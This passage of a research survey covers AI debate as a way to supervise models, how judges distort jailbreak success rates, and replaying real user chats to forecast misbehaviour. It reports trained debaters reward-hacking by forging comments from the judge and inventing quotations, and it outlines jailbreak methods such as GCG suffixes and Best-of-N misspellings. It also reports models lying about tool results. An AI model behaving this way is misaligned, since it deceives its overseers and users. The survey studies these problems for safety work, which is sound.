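To estimate how far such a judge could reach, Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory that a computer needs to solve them. Let $H$ be the judge's procedure, which has to be quick and gives 1 when the judge sides with Alice. If Alice makes one statement $x$ about the question $q$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can win exactly when

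$$\exists x\, \forall y:\; H(q, x, y) = 1,$$

which means that she has a statement that survives every possible reply. Without Bob's reply, the game covers only the class NP, questions where a judge can quickly check a proof of the answer. Each further turn adds another layer to the formula. If longer questions may have proportionately longer debates, the game covers the much larger class PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

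The judge may also need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that if a circuit with $s$ logic gates can compute the answer, the judge has to inspect at most $\log s + 3$ bits of the debate. For a million gates, that is about 23 bits.

The 2018 result assumes debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. In their one experiment, which was much simpler, two programs took turns revealing pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit to a classifier that received only a few pixels. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

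Those are large gains, but the pixels were always genuine, so a debater could mislead the classifier only by choosing which ones to show. A debater who uses words can also make things up. The classifier was also missing most of the image, so even a few well-chosen pixels gave it a lot of new information.

### What the debaters know and the judge doesn't

Early tests of debate with text used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had people argue for opposing answers in debates of one or two turns. The arguments did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, according to the review of earlier work in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026).

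*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) describes a design by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which both debaters read the passage and argue for opposite answers, while the judge sees only their exchange. Debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges, and making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

A separate 2024 study led by Kenton covered mathematics, programming, logic, and questions that combine text with images. When the judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

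The results differ largely because the judges lacked different things. A judge who hasn't seen the passage lacks facts, which a debater can supply in one sentence. A judge with a maths problem on the screen has all the facts but may lack the skill to use them, and an argument helps only if the judge can follow it. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* treats the hidden passage as an advantage of the design, because the judge must rely entirely on the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, suspect that some of the gain from debate comes from debaters passing on evidence rather than from judges checking answers better. The gain shrinks when the judge can read the passage, which supports their view.

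Elasky and colleagues therefore tested judges that could see everything. One model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison setup, called consultancy, the first model argued for its solution without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. The table's score combines precision and recall into one number for correct solutions and another for incorrect ones, then averages the two numbers, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

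| Debaters | Judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change in judge's score, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 |
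| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two changes could be due to chance. The debater's lead in solving problems does not explain the pattern, since it is about 9 points in both the first row and the fourth. Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at judging solutions, and once a critic had spoken, the judges checked much less and tended to summarise the disagreement instead. The experiment can't show which condition matters more, because it had only five pairs and the two conditions always held or failed together.

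Most of the improvement came from judges approving fewer wrong solutions. The critic's opening statement alone produced almost all of the gain, and rebuttals added nothing measurable. This experiment therefore supports a single critique more than debate for judging finished answers.

### People and language models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. They picked ten little-known developments in science and technology and wrote pairs of statements about each, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements, each taking three turns of at most 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic.

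After a debate, the share of participants who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance. The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started below the 50% expected from guessing and so had more room to improve. Its percentages correspond to about 92 people. For a group of that size, 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance.

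Participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. Three quarters of the judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were correct, but only 28% of all judgments were that confident. When small groups voted after the debate, with confident members' votes counting for more, their accuracy improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which may be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) is more favourable to AI judges. Its human judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, and language models with human-like personas did better. Whether an AI judge benefits from debate seems to depend heavily on the model and the setup.

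Carro and colleagues also let AI judges discuss a debate among themselves. In groups of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and an incorrect one 8.6% of the time. In groups that mixed several models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and an incorrect one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed some judges to hold false beliefs, and those judges may have been more reluctant to change their answers. Still, the result for the Claude groups is the opposite of what one would expect if lies were always easier to refute than to tell.

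### Debaters that learn from the verdicts

In all these tests the debaters stayed the same, whereas Irving and colleagues had proposed debate as a way to train them. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained debaters this way in 2026. One model learned to play both Alice, who solved a maths problem, and Bob, who criticised the solution. A weaker model, which stayed fixed, voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, $r$, and Bob's was $1 - r$. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

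For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising while her answers got worse, because she was learning to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. One way she did this was by inserting comments written to look as if they came from the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained one.

With Bob present, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and Alice's accuracy stayed high. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two. The improvement in peak accuracy is small, but the lasting accuracy is more useful, because a developer who doesn't know the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at that point.

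Bob learned to exploit the judge too. In early trials his critiques became very long and he won almost every debate, until the researchers limited him to 50 to 150 words. When they tried a weaker judge, which had to decide without working through the problem first, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Giving Alice a rebuttal made the weaker judge more reliable, although she used it partly to write in capital letters and make accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that without limits on the debaters, current models will probably learn to fool the judge. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

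In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whichever side it favoured. Bob improved slowly at this, but quickly learned to recognise wrong solutions when that was the only task. A model can therefore identify the correct answer and still fail to convince a weaker judge of it. These results all come from maths problems with definite answers. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasion to be harder to tell from sound reasoning where answers are a matter of opinion.

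### A flaw that neither debater can find

In the example with the primes, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong, but in a harder case he may not. *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics questions. The researchers found ways to block several dishonest tactics. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later pick whichever meaning was convenient, so the researchers let the opponent question a saved copy of that debater. But they found no answer to what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that contain a fatal error nobody can locate.

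They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number that nobody can yet factor. Quick tests can prove that a number is not prime without finding its factors, so both debaters can know that RSA-2048 has factors. Suppose Alice nevertheless claims that it has none. She picks a number $X$ and says that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below $X$ and none above it. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could keep narrowing the range until he had factored the number.

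Bob can offer a proof that the quick test works, but that proof also has many steps. Alice can reply that one of the steps is wrong but she doesn't know which. The judge now has two long arguments and the same complaint about each. Spot checks help little, because if one step in a thousand is false, a judge who checks ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it.

Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool anyone, because a judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. They worried more about how easily people could build such arguments about ordinary physics. A dishonest debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if her answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. She then defends that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. If the claims are independent, the probability that ten of them are all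 true is about one in a thousand. The argument almost certainly has a flaw, but neither she nor her opponent knows where it is.

Researchers concluded that a judge can rely on a debate only if the argument is small enough to check or still holds despite a few mistakes. One later protocol avoids this problem by making the debaters write out the whole argument in steps that a person can check, so they can no longer save work by expanding only the disputed part.

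### Forecasts in place of challenges

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, relieved Bob of the need to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether his probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can check. In this last round, Alice receives

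$$a\,(v - p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here $p$ is Bob's probability, and $v$ is 1 if the judge finds the subclaim true and 0 otherwise. Alice's choice $a$ is $+1$ if she called the probability too low, $-1$ if she called it too high and 0 if she accepted it.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten steps, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob forecasts that one step is false and that it is equally likely to be any of the ten. He can therefore reject her conclusion while giving each single step a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks a step and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 when the step is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. On average she gets

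$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Alice can't profit from a flaw she can't find, and if she could find it, Bob could also make a better forecast. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy of Alice's, Bob can use a limited amount of extra computation to produce forecasts that she can't, on average, distinguish from the truth. However, the bound on that computation contains the factor $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time.

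The protocol also makes it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can defeat a correct argument by doubting many of its steps a little. She is sure to win only under two assumptions. The first is stability, which means that if each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$, for some fairly small number $\rho$. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the question is whether a majority do. To overturn the majority, one sixth of all the studies would have to be wrong, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all of its hundred steps has a $\rho$ of 100.

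The second assumption is that an honest Alice can correctly answer every subclaim her argument leads to. If either assumption fails, Bob can still defeat false claims, but the protocol may also reject true ones. That makes it less useful for subjects where the best arguments are long chains of necessary steps.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If the assumptions hold for nearly all questions and training reaches the right equilibrium, Alice answers almost all of them correctly, but any particular answer may be wrong. The rewards that drive this training could be tiny, since the proof guarantees an honest Alice only an average reward of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate with $d$ levels. With $\rho = 4$ and ten levels, that is about one four-millionth. Three researchers who later joined the project found an error in the main theorem of an earlier version of the paper and fixed it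 by changing the definition of stability.

In a comment on the announcement *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes said she was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

A successor protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. In Li, Xun and colleagues' *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Bob may either show that Alice's argument depends too much on single subclaims, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to dispute. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers in a field support her, when at most half do. At least a quarter of the papers she cites must then fail to support her, so if Bob picks one at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If she claims only 50 papers out of 99, a single bad one would overturn her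 majority, and Bob can object to that dependence.

Over $d$ levels, Bob's chance of reaching a false subclaim that the judge can check is at least $1/\rho^d$. With $\rho = 4$ and five levels, that is about one in a thousand, so the debate has to run many times. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that only answers questions. Their method handles the same class of stable arguments as the earlier one, but not delicate ones.

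In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator on reading questions. The two models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative exchanges instead of learning to reason truthfully. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the way such models learn. But they used a model with only a billion parameters on passages of several thousand words, and trained the estimator on another model's verdicts about the subclaims instead of the protocol's rewards. Their failure shows that the protocol is not easy to put into practice, though a stronger model might succeed.

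### Questions that nobody asked

A debate starts from a given question, so it may correct the railway chatbot's wrong answer about a refund without showing whether the same chatbot would print a stranger's address. In the notation for average and worst loss, debate can give a better estimate of $L(x, f(x))$ for an input $x$, but it does not choose $x$. The theorems have the same limit, since one covers the share of correct answers over a distribution of questions and the other covers each question that somebody puts to a debate.

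The company could make the chatbot the subject of the debate and ask whether it ever prints a passenger's address. If Alice says no, Bob can win by producing a message that makes it do so, but he has to search for one as a red teamer would. He would fail if the fault appeared only in response to the factors of RSA-2048. Alice could then divide all possible messages into two halves and claim that neither contains a failure, and Bob would be unable to refute her, as in the argument about factoring.

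Irving and colleagues note that a model trained through debate can answer without an opponent or judge when it is in use, so its answer to an unfamiliar question depends on how well its training carries over. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* therefore also requires, among other things, reliable human judgments and training that continues during use.

The judge and the debaters can also fail on some inputs. A judge's input is the transcript of a debate, and training the debaters amounts to a search for transcripts that the judge gets wrong. That search produced Alice's impersonations and Bob's invented quotations. Human judges have such weaknesses too. Irving has warned that systematic human bias could undermine the whole approach, and gives the example of research on AI safety, where people like to believe that a new method will work. A debater trained on these people's verdicts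 could learn to argue that the method will work because they want to hear it.

A debater's failing input is a question on which it argues dishonestly or badly. Kenton and colleagues instructed one debater, Alice, to give wrong answers and found that training overrode the instruction, since correct answers won more often. The instruction was present throughout training, so following it kept lowering her reward. A model that had learned to lie only on some rare cue would lose no reward in debates without that cue. Kenton and colleagues left tests of such learned misbehaviour to future work.

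## How the count of failures depends on who judges the replies

After a red team has sent a chatbot 100,000 messages, a person or a program has to judge which of the replies are bad. Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a reply judged to be bad. This rate depends on the judge as well as the chatbot.

### Ninety real failures among 1,089 flags

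Suppose 100 of the 100,000 replies are failures, and the judge is a program that flags 90% of failures and 1% of good replies. It flags 90 failures and 999 good replies, so only about 8% of its 1,089 flags are right. The company would report a failure rate of 1.09%, when the real rate is 0.1%.

Now suppose the company fixes the chatbot until only 10 failures remain. The judge catches 9 of them and still flags about 1,000 good replies. The reported rate falls only from 1.09% to 1.01%, although the chatbot now fails a tenth as often.

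A company that knew its judge's error rates could correct for them. If $p$ is the true failure rate, $s$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of good replies it wrongly flags, the reported rate is $q = sp + f(1-p)$, and therefore

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}.$$

When failures are rare, this correction is sensitive to small errors in $f$. If the company believed $f$ was 0.9% when it was really 1%, it would estimate 212 failures instead of 100.

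Judge models can err mostly in one direction. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a judge model's verdicts with people's on 1,148 replies. The judge counted 212 refusals as compliance but only 10 cases of compliance as refusals. As a result, the models being tested appeared to comply 47.7% of the time, compared with 30.1% by the human labels.

Filan asked whether DeepMind's automated search depended on a good detector. Irving answered that the detector only had to avoid too many false negatives, since people can check the replies it flags. In the example, they would read 1,089 replies instead of 100,000, throw out 999 and keep 90 real failures. Filan noted that a detector that flags every reply would have no false negatives but wouldn't save people any work. Irving said that in later work his team also retrained the classifier on people's verdicts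 and repeated the search.

Nobody reads the replies that the judge did not flag, so the ten failures it missed go unnoticed. To find them, people would have to sample the 98,911 unflagged replies, of which about one in 10,000 is a failure. The search was meant to avoid this kind of sampling for rare failures.

### Eight judges and one set of replies

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, 66 of which reported attack success rates. Only five papers developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took their definition from earlier work or left it to the model that judged the replies.

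The researchers then measured how much the choice of judge matters. They tested two open models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, on 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection, using two attacks. One, GCG, adds a string of characters that a program has tuned to make the model agree. The other disables the part of the model's internal activity that leads it to refuse. Eight judges scored all 2,080 replies, and the first author labeled the 1,040 GCG replies by hand, counting 48 successful attacks.

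| Judge of the GCG replies | Successes counted | Real successes missed | False alarms | Share of flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 68 | 7 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 65 | 3 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 33 | 21 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 58 | 35 | 45 | 22% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 48 | 16 | 16 | 67% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 50 | 10 | 12 | 76% |
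| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 65 | 7 | 24 | 63% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 47 | 9 | 8 | 83% |

For a single model, the attack success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge. The human labels gave 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. GPT-4o with a scale and no criteria counted 48 successes, as many as the human annotator, but a third of them were replies the annotator had not counted. The totals happened to match because GPT-4o missed an equal number that the annotator had counted. The rate also depended on the cutoff. This judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and its success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted as successes but 1.3% if only a 5 did.

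All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 replies, nearly all of them failed attacks. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 real successes, the replies a red team is looking for.

The choice of judge can reverse a comparison between models. OpenAI Moderation counted more than twice as many successes against Llama-3 as against Llama-2, mainly because it flagged Llama-3's refusals when they mentioned bombs or weapons. The HarmBench classifier counted more successes against Llama-2, because it missed most of the successes against Llama-3, many of them fake news or fake reviews. This second difference was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The human labels showed little difference between the models. A very large gap, though, holds under almost any judge. Every judge rated the second attack far above GCG, with success rates between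 66% and 97%.

Some of these disagreements are about what counts as harm. A reply can be judged by whether it does what the request said or by whether it could hurt anyone. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier let it pass as parody. The human guideline combined the two standards. Steps for weapons or hacking counted as a successful attack if they looked usable, even if they would not work, but fake news had to be plausible enough to do harm. When a model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, the attack counted as a failure.

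The last column of the table therefore measures agreement with one person applying one written standard. Wan and colleagues call these labels a reference point and not the truth, and acknowledge that an annotator may not be able to tell whether code works or whether a claim about a distant country is false.

### Compliance without content

Two years earlier, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, investigated why so many papers reported success rates near 100%. One paper claimed that translating forbidden questions into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time on GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the replies were mostly empty or incoherent. A judge that looked only for refusals would have counted these useless replies as successes because GPT-4 had not refused.

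Their own judge, StrongREJECT, has a language model decide whether the reply is a refusal and rate how specific and how convincing it is. The score is

$$(1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and each rating runs from 0 to 1. A willing but useless reply scores zero, the same as a refusal.

Five paid labelers rated 1,361 replies on the same scale from 0 to 1. Scores based on a list of refusal phrases averaged 0.48 higher than the labelers' scores, while StrongREJECT's averaged 0.01 higher. The phrase list also tended to rank less useful attacks above more useful ones (its rank correlation with the labelers was −0.39).

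Souly and colleagues traced this to the attacks' tendency to make a model's answers worse. They tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model whose makers had removed its safety training so that it would answer forbidden questions without any trick. The attacks that were best at preventing refusals in other models tended to lower the quality of Dolphin's answers. The same attacks also lowered GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions. A judge that checks only for refusals therefore tends to favor attacks that make the answers worse.

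### Searches that find the judge's mistakes

A judge that agrees well with people on one set of replies can do badly once a search has selected the replies. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), researchers ran five attacks on four open models and used a version of the StrongREJECT judge to flag harmful replies. People then checked 6,642 of the flagged replies and found 1,437, or 22%, harmful (the paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless). They counted partial compliance as harmful even if the instructions would have failed in practice, so an overly strict definition of harm doesn't explain the result.

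One cause is sheer repetition. An attack called Best-of-N sends up to 10,000 randomly misspelled versions of a request and succeeds if the judge flags any of the replies. Suppose the model never fails, but the judge wrongly flags one good reply in a thousand. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.999^{10{,}000} \approx 0.99995.$$

The attack would almost certainly "succeed" against a model with no failures at all.

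*Escaping Alignment* (2026) contains a test on this scale, with 30,000 replies from one model to each of 400 harmful requests. One judge flagged 4.4% of the 12 million replies, another flagged 0.3%, and both flagged the same 0.12%. The judge that flagged fewer replies still flagged at least one for 398 of the 400 requests. With that many attempts per request, two judges can differ about fifteenfold in how often they flag single replies and both find that nearly every request succeeded at least once.

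The other cause is optimisation. A judge's score reflects both real harm and the judge's errors, and a search that uses the score as feedback keeps whatever raises it. If the model has become hard to push into real harm, the search can raise the score more easily by exploiting the judge's errors, even if no one intends it to. The same kind of reward hacking led trained debaters to forge comments from the judge.

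*A Coin Flip for Safety* included a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to improve its strings. On the replies this attack drew from one model, a separate judge, JailJudge, separated harmful from harmless about as well as guessing. It scored 0.48 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5, compared with 0.64 for ordinary GCG. People also found the later replies in a search no more harmful than the early ones. But the researchers had kept only flagged replies, which were already fairly harmful at the start, and this weakens the result.

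The paper's title refers to a test in which four judges did little better than chance on a sample that was half harmful and half harmless. StrongREJECT had already rated every reply in the sample as harmful, so the sample lacked the obvious refusals that made up most of Wan and colleagues' replies. The result therefore applies to doubtful replies, not to everything a chatbot writes.

The researchers suggest multiplying each attack's success rate by the share of its flagged replies that people confirm as failures. In one case this moved Best-of-N from the most successful attack to the least. The correction is rough because an attack that collects many flagged replies to one request is more likely to have at least one real failure among them. If 22% of flags are right and the errors are independent, ten flags include at least one real failure 92% of the time. The researchers therefore recommend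 collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first, as is usual.

### More judges and more detailed rubrics

Using several judges at least shows how much the result depends on the choice of judge. *MultiBreak* (2026) reports that two recent judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% for the same two models. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found that judges agreed only moderately on individual replies, and it reports its own results under more than one judge.

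Having several judges vote is of limited help because judges make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the four judges were nearly unanimous about some kinds of request but still disagreed with people. When three of the judges misjudged a reply, the fourth tended to misjudge it too.

More detailed judging instructions seem to help. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six judging methods, using the same underlying model for all that needed one, and their agreement with people still differed substantially. The best were StrongREJECT and JADES, which both break the verdict into parts. JADES does this by splitting a harmful request into smaller criteria and scoring each. Replies that neither refuse nor clearly help were still hard to classify.

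### Training the judge with the attacker and the defender

If attacks increasingly exploit a fixed judge's mistakes, developers can try to keep training the judge too. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains three copies of the same Qwen3 model in turn as attacker, defender and judge. The attacker disguises harmful requests and is rewarded for bad replies from the defender or several other models, but penalized for repeating itself. The defender loses a point for a risky reply, gets nothing for a plain refusal and gains a point for a safe, helpful answer. The judge learns to tell these three kinds of reply apart from fresh examples produced by the other two roles. Other models vote on the labels for its training examples, so the method needs almost no human labeling.

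With the largest, 14-billion-parameter models, the attacker's success rate against Qwen3-8B rose from 22% to 68%. GPT-5.2 judged these attacks, so the rise did not come only from the attacker learning to fool its training partner. The defender's failure rate on JailbreakBench, a fixed set of harmful requests, fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, and its scores on reasoning tests barely changed.

The judge improved less, from 97.0% to 98.2% accuracy. A judge with 8 billion parameters went from 54.9% to 64.3%, so it still misjudged more than a third of the replies. The test may also have been too easy, because the researchers kept only replies on which two automatic labeling methods agreed and then had experts check them. This selection removes many of the doubtful cases where judges tend to fail.

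Training the roles together, with a penalty for repetition, kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained alone and without the penalty succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but only 0.2% against a stronger one, and its attacks were almost identical to one another. With joint training and the penalty, the figures were 85.4% and 6.6%. The researchers removed the defender's and the judge's training together, so the comparison cannot show how much training the judge contributed. Tan and colleagues warn that the judge's errors may grow from one round to the next. A mistake shared by the models that supply the labels would pass to the judge, and then to the attacker and defender.

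### A critic and a defender before the judge

Trained critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, and some evidence suggests that critiques also help safety judges. In *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025) had one model argue that a reply was harmful, another defend it, and a third give the verdict. They compared the verdicts with human labels on 11,100 replies using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

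With Qwen3-14B in all three roles, kappa was 0.73, compared with 0.55 for an earlier method that also combined several models and used the same Qwen3-14B. GPT-4o judging alone reached 0.76 at about twice the price. Most of the gain came within a few rounds of argument.

The new method also screens out refusals, removes garbled text and picks five aspects of safety for the models to argue about, so its lead over the earlier method cannot be credited entirely to the debate. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage, because the researchers sent a reply for a second human review when the first human score differed too much from GPT-4o's or another model's. The reviewers did not see those scores, but labels that disagreed with GPT-4o were more likely to be reviewed again.

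Llama Guard 3's agreement with people was about zero on these replies, whereas Wan and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.79 for it on theirs. The attacks, the target models and the human standards all differed. A developer therefore cannot look up a judge's agreement with people once and rely on it for the next attack. Lin and colleagues also did not run a search against their own judge, which would show whether an attacker can learn to fool both the judge and the defender.

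### What red teamers are told to look for

The count also depends on the instructions that start the search. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found instructions ranging from a single sentence to more than five hundred words. Some defined harm in detail, while others just asked people to make the AI behave badly.

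To measure the effect, the researchers took five sets of instructions written for human red teamers and had a language model adapt each to three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the levels were physical harm in general, loss of life, and instructions for making the poison ricin. The same language model then followed each of the 45 versions to write 100 attacks, which it refined against five target models. This gave 22,500 attacks, of which 20,812 produced usable results.

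| Instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| With examples / without | 21.7% / 14.4% |
| With a definition of harm / without | 15.1% / 18.7% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| General harm / narrower harm / specific harm | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |

The most specific instructions did better than all the vaguer ones for psychological harm, at 22.7%, but worse than all of them for physical harm, at 12.5%. The low figure for physical harm was partly due to one heavily guarded model, which refused much more often when the attacks concerned something as recognisable as ricin. A team that asked only about ricin could conclude that such a model was safe, even though vaguer requests would have exposed more failures.

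The researchers estimate that changing the kind of harm typically shifts the odds of success by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the target model. The results for examples and definitions are less certain, because the five original texts differed in other ways besides whether they included them. People might also respond to the instructions differently from a language model. One model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged every reply, so some instructions may have scored higher only because their attacks caused it to raise more false alarms.

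## Replaying real user conversations with a new model

A developer can't tell from an attack success rate how many bad replies ordinary users will receive, because few users write like red teamers. But a developer who is about to replace a chatbot's model already has a large sample of what users write, from their conversations with the current model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* how OpenAI replays such conversations with the new model to forecast how often it will misbehave. They call this deployment simulation.

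### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose someone has planned a holiday with ChatGPT. The researchers pick one of that user's messages at random and delete everything after it. The unreleased model reads the remaining conversation and writes the next reply, which the user never sees.

The researchers replay a large random sample of conversations with the new model. An automated auditor then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. For each kind on the list, they write fixed instructions for a judge, the model GPT-5 Thinking. The share of replies that the judge flags is their forecast of how often that misbehaviour will occur after release. Once the model is released, the same judge labels its real replies using the same instructions, so the researchers can check how accurate the forecast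 was.

The forecast is an average loss,

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{old}}}\big[L(x, f_{\text{new}}(x))\big],$$

where $D_{\text{old}}$ is the distribution of conversations with the old model and $f_{\text{new}}$ is the new model. Users will actually experience the same average over $D_{\text{new}}$, the conversations they have after the release. The two averages agree if people keep asking for similar things and if the new model behaves in the replay as it does in the product.

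Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 Thinking to GPT-5.4 Thinking. These models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and a program removed identifying details beforehand. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files.

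Of the list's 20 categories, eleven concerned forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment or encouragement of self-harm. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or promising to keep working in the background. For these, the judge also read the chain of thought, because it may show that the model knew its statement was false.

### How close the forecasts came

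The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for seven of the 20 categories. "Lying about tools" means misreporting or inventing what a tool returned. "Fabricated facts" are statements that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
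| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the typical error across all the models as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. The largest errors were more than ten times that size.

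A developer could also make a forecast without running anything, by assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. To compare the two approaches, the researchers scored each forecast $p$ by

$$-\frac{1}{N}\big(K \log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big),$$

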